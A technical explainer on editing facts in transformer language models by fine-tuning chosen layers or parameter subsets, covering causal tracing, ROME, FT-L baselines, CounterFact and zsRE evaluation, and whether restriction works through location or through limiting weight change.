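# Editing facts in language models by fine-tuning chosen layers, modules or sparse parameter subsets

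## Editing a fact by training only part of a model

Model editing means changing particular facts in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and it learns many facts in the process. For example, a competent model continues "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". Facts change, and models learn some of them wrong, but a full training run is far too expensive a way to fix one answer.

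Some specialized editing methods attach extra memory to the model, some train a second network to predict the right weight changes, and some solve an equation for a small change to one matrix. Restricted fine-tuning is simpler than any of these. It uses ordinary gradient training on the new fact but changes only a chosen part of the model's weights.

A fact is usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit replaces the object. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) gives the example of changing "Paris" to "Rome", and the examples below use the same edit. The new fact is deliberately false so that the model is unlikely to have learned it beforehand, and an answer of "Rome" after training can be attributed to the training.

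### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that many editing experiments use, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its result to each vector it receives.

Attention moves information between tokens, for instance from the vector at "Tower" to the vector at "in". It has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to draw on, the value matrix determines what to take from them, and the output matrix writes the result back.

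The MLP then processes each token's vector separately. In Llama-3-8B, its up-projection matrix expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, a nonlinear function acts on the longer vector, and the down-projection matrix shrinks it back to 4,096. Llama models have a third MLP matrix, the gate, which is the same size as the up-projection. Its output scales the expanded vector entry by entry. The MLP adds W·k to the token's vector, where k is the expanded vector that enters the down-projection W. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

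### What freezing does

Suppose that only the down-projection weights in layer 20 may change. Each training step runs the prompt through the entire model and computes the loss, −log P(Rome | The Eiffel Tower is located in), which is large while the model still predicts "Paris". Backpropagation then works back from the loss through layers 32 to 21 and into layer 20, and finds the direction in which to change each down-projection weight to lower the loss. The optimizer moves those weights a small step that way and leaves all the others unchanged. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a baseline of this kind, which trained one layer with the Adam optimizer and early stopping.

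The frozen layers still affect the edit. Layers 21 to 32 process the output of the edited layer 20, and the gradient passes back through them, so training fits the change in layer 20 to their existing weights.

Freezing the rest of the model doesn't protect its other answers either, because every prompt passes through layer 20. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, one step on a single token changes W by −η·g·kᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output and k is the token's expanded vector. For another prompt, with expanded vector k′, this shifts the MLP's output by −η·g·(k·k′), in proportion to the overlap between the two vectors. Adam rescales each weight's step, so with Adam this holds only roughly. A reworded question about the Eiffel Tower should overlap strongly with the original, which is how an edit carries over to it. A question about the Louvre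 probably overlaps as well, and there the shift is interference, an unwanted change in answers that use the trained weights.

### How many weights each choice sets free

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, compared five choices of what to train in each layer: the entire layer, the attention, the MLP, the up-projection alone and the down-projection alone. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so there are 160 places to put an edit. The five choices differ a good deal in size. The parameter counts below are calculated from the model's matrix shapes, which are listed in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024), a paper about saving memory in training.

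| What may change | Matrices | Free weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down-projection | one of 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 0.7% |
| Up-projection | one of 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 0.7% |
| All attention | two of 4,096 × 4,096, two of 4,096 × 1,024 | 41.9 million | 0.5% |
| Whole MLP | three of 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million | 2.2% |
| Entire layer | all seven | 218.1 million | 2.7% |

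The 32 layers come to about 6.98 billion weights. Two vocabulary matrices of 128,256 × 4,096, one at each end of the model, bring the total to 8.03 billion. The shapes agree with the configuration that Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024): 32 layers, a model dimension of 4,096, an MLP dimension of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 key and value heads. The sharing explains the narrow attention matrices, since each head is 128 wide and eight of them make 1,024. (A sentence in the memory paper gives the MLP dimension as 13,824, but that contradicts both its own listing and Meta's table.)

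So a researcher who switches from the down-projection to the whole MLP changes the location of the edit and also triples the number of weights being trained. If paraphrases then improve, either change could be the reason. Switching to attention reduces the number of weights instead, since all four attention matrices together hold fewer weights than one MLP matrix. Comparisons between layers are easier to interpret because the down-projection in layer 5 is the same size as the one in layer 25.

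Two edits with the same number of free weights can still change them by different amounts, because the learning rate, the number of steps and any explicit limit on the update also affect the size of the change. "Capacity" in this literature can mean either the number of free weights or the size of their change, and an edit can have many free weights but change them only slightly. A single down-projection has 59 million free weights in which to store a one-word answer, so the number alone is hardly a tight limit.

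### What counts as a good edit

Reliability is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the new answer. In the running example, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the edit succeeds if the model continues with "Rome".

Paraphrase generalization is the share of reworded prompts, such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is", for which the model gives the new answer. A model can pass the reliability test but fail this one if it has learned to answer "Rome" only for one exact wording.

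Specificity, which many papers call locality, is how much the answers to unrelated or neighbouring prompts stay the same after an edit. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still complete "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The 2023 distillation paper uses a harder test that puts the edited fact before the prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in".

General capability is the edited model's score on broad benchmarks. Yang, Tang and colleagues average five of them, covering exam questions in 57 subjects, open-domain questions, sentiment, German–English translation and school arithmetic, such as "If one ticket costs 12 euros, how much do five cost?" The unedited instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B averages 57.26 on this set, so an edited model at 57 has lost nothing measurable and one at 25 is badly damaged. They report capability in place of specificity, but an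 edit that also moved the Louvre to Rome would be a failure of specificity and could still lose almost nothing on this average.

Some papers add portability, which asks whether the new fact carries into reasoning: which country is the Eiffel Tower in now?

The scores are also calculated in different ways. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) measures reliability as the share of the possible gain in probability that an edit achieves, (p after − p before) / (1 − p before), where p is the probability of the new answer. If P(Rome) rises from 0.02 to 0.80, the score is 0.78/0.98, or about 0.80. The paper's specificity score starts at 1 and falls as the edit changes the probability of "Rome" on the Louvre prompt, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.30 gives about 0.71.

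### zsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets supply most of the prompts. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) began as a set of questions for testing whether a system could extract facts from text. Editing researchers adapted it by pairing each question with a new target answer. The version that Meng and colleagues used has 10,000 records, each with one fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. The unrelated fact, which might be the date of a clock tower in London, is a weak test of specificity because an edit is most likely to damage facts about neighbouring subjects, and a random fact is seldom about one of them.

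Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder than zsRE. Each of its 21,919 records has a false target to which the model initially assigns a much lower probability than the true answer. Each record also has two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts about subjects that share the original object. For example, the Louvre is a neighbour of the Eiffel Tower because both are in Paris. The same method can score very differently on the two datasets. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, specificity fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 on zsRE but from 78.1 to 40.4 on CounterFact. On the larger GPT-J, it fell from 83.0 to 10.3 on CounterFact.

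CounterFact's own scores compare the probabilities of two answers, which is a less strict test than requiring the model to produce the new answer. An edit counts as reliable if the model assigns a higher probability to "Rome" than to "Paris", even if it would have written "London".

The dataset's paraphrases also begin with unrelated text, which affects every paraphrase score on it. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) describes them as rewordings with this text in front, and Hase and colleagues say the text is there intentionally because it ought not to affect the answer. Yang, Tang and colleagues print the example "Andrey Tcheboharev (9.) What sport does Dave Winfield play? They play", in which everything from "What" onwards is the original edit prompt, with no rewording.

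A low paraphrase score on CounterFact can therefore mean that the edit did not carry over to a rewording, or only that an unrelated name in the prompt disrupted the model's answer. The second problem is fairly easy to reduce. Yang, Tang and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B by training one matrix, and got a paraphrase score of 11.77%. When they put five random prefixes in front of each training prompt, the score rose to 44.90%, and reliability was 99.73% both times.

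### Teacher forcing and free generation

In ordinary use, a model writes its answer by free generation, or autoregressive decoding: it produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Many editing papers instead score answers by teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator joins the question to the correct answer, feeds both to the model in a single pass, and reads the model's prediction at each position of the answer. The model's earlier mistakes therefore never enter the input.

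A longer target such as "Rome, Italy" shows the effect. It has three tokens if the comma counts as one. An unedited model wrongly predicts "Paris" at the first position. But the evaluator then supplies "Rome", so the model may well predict the comma next, and after "Rome," it will very likely predict "Italy". It would then score two out of three without having learned the new fact, even though in free generation it would write "Paris, France".

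Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer. The evaluation covers only as many positions as the correct answer has, so it misses anything the model would have written next.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions from QAEdit, their benchmark of ordinary question-answering problems. One baseline, FT-M, fine-tunes one layer's MLP with the loss taken over the whole new answer. When the test prompt was identical to the training prompt, its reliability was 1.000 under both teacher forcing and free generation. When task instructions came before the question, reliability fell to 0.937 under teacher forcing and 0.800 under free generation.

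The length of the output mattered more. With the bare question, free generation and another language model as the judge, FT-M scored 1.000 when the evaluators cut the output to the length of the correct answer, and 0.202 when the model had to stop by itself. In the second case, the model would give the right answer and then repeat it or add something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model answered "April 1st" and then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

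Some of that collapse happens because the training data never showed the model where an answer stops. Yang, Tang and colleagues add an end-of-answer marker to every training target. They also score reliability and paraphrases by free generation, so their results can't be compared directly with those from 2022. When two papers disagree about how well fine-tuning works, differences in scoring are the first thing to check.

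### Where, or how little

Restricted fine-tuning usually does less damage than training the whole model. This may be because it trains the right part of the model or because it limits how much the weights can change. Meng and colleagues argued that middle-layer MLPs store facts, based on causal tracing, a method that corrupts the subject in a prompt and measures which restored internal state brings back the right answer. FT-L, a common baseline, trains the MLP of a layer chosen by causal tracing and also limits how far each weight can move. If the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome after an FT-L edit and still places the Louvre in Paris, the layer may have been the right one, or the weights may have had too little room to disturb other facts.

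Restricting training to part of a model may help because of where it allows changes or because of how little it allows to change. If the location matters, searching for the weights that hold a fact is worthwhile, and training an equal number of weights elsewhere should work worse. If the amount of change matters, an equally small update elsewhere should work about as well, and the search is unnecessary.

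## The view that restriction works because facts are stored in particular places

On the storage view, a language model keeps a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, in an identifiable set of weights, so training those weights changes the fact and freezing the rest protects everything else. The argument for this view begins with an interpretation of what MLP matrices do, but its main evidence comes from experiments that trace a fact through the model as it answers.

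### MLPs as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated an MLP as a kind of lookup table. Leaving out bias terms, they wrote the layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the token's vector, K is the up-projection, f is the nonlinear function and V is the down-projection. Each row of K is a key. If x matches a key well, their product is large, and f turns that product into a coefficient. The coefficient scales the matching row of V, which is the value, and the layer's output is the sum of all the scaled values. (The key and value matrices in attention are a different thing with the same names.)

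To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that gave the largest coefficients and asked graduate students in language processing to describe any pattern. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

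The values were harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied each value by the model's output matrix, which gives a ranking of the vocabulary, and checked whether the top word was the word that had followed the key's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A single pair also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activates 10% to 50% of a layer's pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top words of all its values.

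This is good evidence that MLPs detect patterns and promote words, but weaker evidence that particular pairs store facts. The study found no pair that holds a fact such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and a fact could easily be spread over hundreds of pairs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the MLP layer.

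### Tracing one fact through the model

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the internal states that matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. The method runs the model in three ways on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt as usual. The researchers save the vector for every token at every layer and record the probability of "Seattle".
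2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The model can still read "is in downtown" but has lost track of which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restoration run.** They repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved vector, for instance the one at layer 15 for "le", the last piece of "Needle". The model computes everything after that point without further interference.

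They repeat the third run for each token and layer, which gives a map of where a clean vector helps. Two differences summarize the result:

Total effect = P(Seattle | clean) − P(Seattle | corrupted)

Indirect effect = P(Seattle | restored) − P(Seattle | corrupted)

If the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.55, the total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect is 0.45, so restoring one clean vector recovers more than half of the probability lost to the noise.

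Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoration helped most at the last token of the prompt in the top layers, as expected because the model's prediction is computed from there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At layer 15, restoring the single vector at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss.

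A vector in the middle of the network is the sum of what earlier attention and MLP modules have added, so its importance doesn't reveal which module supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the modules' outputs separately. Restoring a single MLP's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. The 6.6 points are the joint effect of ten MLPs centred on about layer 17, so they don't show that any one MLP stores the fact.

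Their next experiment is the best evidence that these MLPs do some of the recalling and don't merely pass information along. The researchers restored a clean vector but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers mostly kept it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such change. A natural reading is that a low-layer vector identifies the Space Needle but doesn't contain "Seattle" until the middle MLPs have processed it, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers.

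From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that identifies a subject and add what the model has memorized about it, and that attention in the high layers then copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, the storage view identifies a band of layers but gives no reason to prefer one layer within it.

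### How well the site holds up in other models

The same researchers found a similar early site in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more there. They also reported exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows", at the start of the name.

Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) calls a ranking of layers by causal effect a "principled basis" for that choice. The layers that tracing identifies differ between models. *Moir* (2026) places them at layers 2 to 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, with the peak at layer 4, while *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B based on its own traces. Tracing also needs a model that knows the fact. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) repeats the Space Needle trace on six Pythia models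 and gets a usable signal only from the largest, because the others assign almost no probability to "Seattle" even in the clean run.

The MLP part of the claim is less well supported than the token part. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 known facts in each of a range of models. It found the familiar early MLP site in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found that the MLP site was the main one in Qwen2.5-7B, with early attention second. The results may differ because of model size, since the Qwen model in Choe and colleagues' main results has only 1.5 billion weights, or because the two teams traced facts differently.

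Park and Jo mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes and can look both ways along the text. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the last subject token is the first position from which the whole name is visible, so it would be a convenient place to look up facts whatever the weights were like. Diffusion models don't have this constraint, yet Park and Jo found peaks at the same token and in the same early-to-middle MLPs in two of them. These peaks were weaker and more spread out than in ordinary models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in one of the two, LLaDA-8B, no single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, while layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78, or 0.94 with the first layer's attention added.

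The map also depends on which part of the prompt the researchers corrupt. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues added noise to the relation ("is a citizen of") instead of the subject. The important position was then the last relation token, with MLP activity running from the early to the middle-late layers. They argue that an edit at the subject token happens too early to take the relation into account. In their example, editing the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship also changes the model's answers about his wife. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the layers also vary with the form of a rule. Formulas and descriptions peak in earlier layers, and worked instances peak in middle ones.

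### Writing a fact into one matrix

Tracing works on the vectors that pass through a model, not on the weights that editing changes. To connect tracing to editing, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes a fact directly into one layer's down-projection W. They treated W as a memory that takes the whole expanded vector as a key k and returns the value v = W·k, whereas Geva and colleagues assigned one key to each neuron.

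To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a new key and a new value. The key k\* is the average expanded vector at the last subject token over a set of short random texts that end in "Space Needle". The value v\* comes from gradient descent, but on a vector and not on weights: the optimizer looks for an MLP output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME then solves for the matrix that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible:

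W_new = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The vector Λ is proportional to v\* − W·k\*, the gap between the desired output and the current one. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions are common among expanded vectors.

ROME's update resembles the −η·g·kᵀ of a plain gradient step, which is also a column vector times a row vector. But fine-tuning sums such a term over every token in the prompt, including "is" and "in", which changes how the layer treats those words in other sentences. ROME uses only the last subject token. Its factor C⁻¹ also shrinks the directions that ordinary text uses heavily. For another prompt with expanded vector k′, the change in the MLP's output depends on k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′ instead of the plain overlap k·k′, and for unrelated text that should usually be smaller.

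The difference in freedom is smaller than it might seem. When only one down-projection is trainable, the layers below it stay fixed, so its input vectors for the training prompt never change. With plain gradient descent, though not with Adam, the total update is therefore a sum of at most one outer product per token, however many steps are taken.

Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token. Paraphrase generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18, close to the centre of the traced MLP effect. Every layer's down-projection has the same shape and every edit was rank-one, so matrix size can't explain the pattern. This result is the paper's strongest support for the storage view, but ROME builds its keys and values around the subject token, and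 gradient training could behave differently. Hase and colleagues later tested the link between tracing and editing fact by fact.

The paper's comparison with attention is less convincing. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of layer 33, where attention had its strongest traced effect, limiting how far each weight could move. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it described a symbol of France. The model edited with ROME described a symbol of Rome. They took this as a sign that attention reads facts out and MLPs hold them. But they compared bounded fine-tuning with ROME, and bounded fine-tuning of an MLP also does badly on paraphrases.

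### The fine-tuning baselines of 2022

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two kinds of restricted fine-tuning. Both trained one layer's down-projection at a learning rate of 0.0005 until the loss reached 0.03. The second, which they called FT+L and later papers write as FT-L, also clamped every weight to within a small distance ε of its starting value after each step. The table's three columns give what the paper calls efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores on CounterFact, for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J.

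| Model | Method | Reliability | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning, no bound | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning, no bound | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
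| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning without the bound carried over to paraphrases but damaged neighbouring facts, while fine-tuning with it preserved neighbouring facts but carried over poorly to paraphrases. Only ROME did well on both, and these results did much to establish fine-tuning as the field's weak baseline. The gap was much narrower on the easier zsRE benchmark, where unbounded fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL scored 82.1 on paraphrases and ROME scored 88.1.

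The three methods edited different layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, ROME edited layer 18. The appendix gives layer 1 for unbounded fine-tuning and layer 0 for FT-L. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, unbounded fine-tuning used layer 21 and FT-L again used layer 0.

The researchers chose these layers by fine-tuning at different layers on 50 random CounterFact records, for at most 25 steps. For FT-L they also tried three values of ε. They chose layer 1 because specificity was slightly better there than at layer 0, and layer 21 because specificity had a relative peak there. For FT-L they looked for the best combination of specificity and performance on paraphrases. They did not use causal tracing to choose the layer for either baseline.

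Later papers often describe FT-L differently. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a widely used survey, attributes FT-L to Meng and colleagues and describes it as training the layer that causal tracing identified. That is wrong for the 2022 experiments but matches what some researchers did later. *In-Context Editing* (2024) applies FT-L and FT-M to the same layers as MEMIT, ROME's successor for making many edits at once. These are layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 and 4 to 8 in Llama 2. Yang and colleagues complain that fine-tuning baselines copied their editing locations from other methods in this way.

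The survey's FT-L also changes the loss. It uses the model's prediction at the last token to raise the probability of every token in the new answer, which the survey treats as a departure from ordinary fine-tuning. "FT-L" can therefore mean a bounded update to layer 0 in one paper and an update to several traced layers with an unusual loss in another. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) adds a third version. It explains FT-L by the idea that a fact fits into a small, identifiable part of the network, but it drops the bound and picks the layer by a sweep over six layers and three learning rates.

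The baselines' layers came from the sweep, so ROME and the baselines in the 2022 table differed in both method and layer. ROME's lead therefore doesn't show whether training at the traced site beats training elsewhere. The two GPT-J baselines also don't isolate the effect of the bound, because one trained layer 21 and the other layer 0. The sweep is weak evidence against the storage view, since it could have selected the traced layers, but three of its four choices were at the very bottom of the network. However, it used only fifty records, and the researchers chose the unbounded baseline's layers mainly for specificity, so a different weighting of the scores might have favoured the middle layers.

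### What the storage view predicts

If facts are stored in particular places, training the weights located there should work better than training an equal number elsewhere, given the same data, loss and number of steps, and a similar amount of weight change. Both paraphrase accuracy and specificity should be higher, because a larger update alone could improve paraphrases while making neighbouring facts worse. Reliability is a poor test because almost any layer can be trained to produce a one-word answer.

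If the conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable is right, scores should be high and roughly level across the layers that tracing identifies, and lower on either side. The traced layers differ between GPT-2 XL and Llama, so the high-scoring layers should differ too. Training MLPs should work better than training attention in models where tracing locates facts in MLPs, but perhaps not in small Qwen models. If different facts trace to different layers, the best layer to train should vary with the fact.

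The same reasoning applies to parts smaller than a layer. Editing knowledge neurons, small sets of MLP neurons that researchers select for a particular fact, should work better than editing the same number of random neurons. Mechanistic unlearning, which trains the components that recall a fact, should produce edits that are harder to bypass by asking a different question.

Some failures wouldn't refute the view, because training may leave the old record in place and write a new one elsewhere that overrides it. A model could store "Paris" in the middle layers and still learn "Rome" near the top. Park and Jo found a milder mismatch for MEMIT, where the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, and they chose their layers by measuring edits directly. But defending the view this way gives up its practical claim, because if a new fact can be stored equally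 well away from the old one, knowing where the old one is doesn't help anyone choose which weights to train.

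## The view that restriction works because it limits how much can change

Restricted fine-tuning of facts began with *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020). Contrary to the storage view, the paper assumed that each fact is spread over many weights and that each weight affects many facts. If so, an editor cannot train only the weights that hold a fact, and can at best limit the edit so that it disturbs other facts as little as possible. The clamp on weight changes in FT-L goes back to this work.

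### Changing 32 facts in BERT

Most of the experiments used BERT, an older Google model that fills in a masked word instead of continuing a text. BERT-Base has 110 million weights and 12 layers, which the researchers call blocks and number from 0. Each block has about 7 million weights. The facts came from zsRE and T-REx, a set of 34,039 facts from Wikipedia. Before editing, the researchers trained BERT-Base on T-REx, which raised its accuracy there from 28.85% to 50.50%.

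They then picked between 32 and 2,048 facts, gave each a new object that fitted the relation (a dancer's birthplace might change from Sydney to London), and trained the model only on the new versions. The test questions were worded differently from the training text, so accuracy on the changed facts reflects both reliability and paraphrase generalization.

Ideally, training would lower the loss on the new facts while keeping the loss on all the old ones nearly constant. Checking the old facts at every step is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues limited the weights instead:

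minimize L_new(θ) subject to |θᵢ − θᵢ⁰| ≤ δ for every weight i

θ⁰ is the model before the edit, and a clamp after each Adam step enforces the bound, as in FT-L. Limiting the overall length of the change gave less stable results than limiting the change to each weight. The table shows accuracy in percent for BERT-Base on T-REx.

| Facts changed | Block trained | Bound | Changed facts | Other facts |
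|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | none | 77.50 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 5 | none | 77.50 | 15.09 |
| 32 | 11 | none | 82.50 | 1.12 |
| 32 | 11 | yes | 77.84 | 43.40 |
| 512 | 0 | yes | 72.85 | 21.06 |
| 512 | 5 | yes | 71.09 | 16.19 |
| 512 | 11 | yes | 69.86 | 14.71 |

Freezing eleven of the twelve blocks did little by itself to protect the facts that were not meant to change. When only block 0 was trained, without the bound, the model learned most of the changed facts but lost nearly all the others. With the bound, training only block 11 lowered accuracy on the other facts by 7 points, from 50.50%.

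Raising the bound, δ, let the model learn more of the changed facts but lowered its accuracy on the rest. The researchers trained block 0 of a BERT-Base that had not had the extra T-REx training and started at 28.85% accuracy. With δ at 0.001, the model got 15.63% of the changed facts right and kept 27.78% accuracy on the rest. At 0.002 the figures were 58.13% and 23.51%, and at 0.004 they were 71.25% and 17.69%. For the main results, the researchers chose δ to maximize the average of the two accuracies, which is also the score they reported, so those figures are a best case.

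Freezing did help once δ limited how much the weights could change. Training only the best block of BERT worked better than training all twelve, even with δ tuned for both. ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so no block can be trained alone, and after 32 edits its accuracy on other facts fell from 47.96% to 25.56%. ALBERT differs from BERT in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

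The best block to fine-tune also depended on how many facts were changed. In both BERT-Base and BERT-Large, it was the last block for 32 facts and became the first as the number grew. This doesn't fit the storage view well, since editing other facts alongside a fact shouldn't change where that fact is stored. It also doesn't fit the view that restriction works only by limiting how much can change, because the blocks are all the same size and yet gave different results.

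Accuracy fell as the number of edits increased, especially on the unchanged facts, and Zhu and colleagues blamed the small capacity of a single layer. If they meant storage capacity, the arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. Specifying one token from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 takes about 15 bits, so 2,048 answers of a few tokens each come to roughly 100,000 bits. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, put the capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a block of 7 million weights could hold at least 14 million bits.

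But old knowledge already takes up some of that room, and a full model has to overwrite something. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights mostly on English, then trained them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Nobody has measured how full one block of BERT is, but 2,048 facts would add very little to it.

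### Number, size and overlap

Zhu and colleagues limited both the number of weights that could change, by freezing blocks, and the size of the change, through δ. Some later editing methods limit only the size. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes RECT, which restricts how much weights change relative to their values, and another method that penalizes the overall size of an update.

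An editor can also limit how much an edit overlaps with the model's other behavior by steering the change into directions that other prompts hardly use. AlphaEdit does this by projecting each update so that it has almost no effect on existing knowledge. Such an update can be large and involve many weights. Sparse memory fine-tuning, which trains a few memory slots that other text rarely uses, also aims to limit overlap, but it reduces the number of free weights too.

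Reducing the number of free weights doesn't automatically reduce the size of the change, and can even increase it.

### What one training step does to another answer

Let L be the loss on the edit, "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome", and let M be the loss on a fact that should stay the same, "The Louvre is in Paris". For each weight i, let gᵢ be the gradient of L and hᵢ the gradient of M. Let S be the set of trainable weights. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes each weight in S by −η·gᵢ and leaves the rest alone. For a small step, the change in each loss is the sum of gradient times change over the weights that moved:

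ΔL ≈ −η · Σ gᵢ² (over i in S)

ΔM ≈ −η · Σ gᵢ·hᵢ (over i in S)

No term in the first sum can be negative, so each extra free weight either speeds up the edit or has no effect on it. Terms in the second sum can have either sign. A weight harms the Louvre fact only if gᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, so that the change that makes "Rome" more likely for the Eiffel Tower makes "Paris" less likely for the Louvre. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) arranges such products for all pairs of examples into a matrix, and notes that updates on one example affect others because the examples share weights.

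If S is one down-projection and each prompt contributes a single token, the second sum equals (g·g′)(k·k′), the overlap between the two gradients at the MLP's output multiplied by the overlap between the two expanded vectors. The Louvre fact is then at risk if its input resembles the Eiffel Tower's and its answer depends on the same output directions.

Both sums split neatly into blocks. Write a for a block's share of Σ gᵢ² and d for its share of −Σ gᵢ·hᵢ. The wanted change is η times the sum of a over the trained blocks, and the unwanted change is η times the sum of d. The damage per unit of edit is therefore

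Σ d / Σ a

which is an average of the blocks' own ratios d/a, weighted by a. Freezing a block removes it from the average. That lowers the damage only if the block's ratio is worse than the average of the others.

In this example with invented numbers, a model has three blocks with a = 6, 3 and 1. In case A, d = 3, 1.5 and 0.5, so the ratio d/a is 0.5 in every block. In case B, d = 3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the ratios are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Each row of the table uses the learning rate that makes the edit loss fall by exactly 1.

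| Trained | Learning rate | Rise in Louvre loss, case A | Rise in Louvre loss, case B | Length of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three blocks | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Early block only | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Middle block only | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Late block only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

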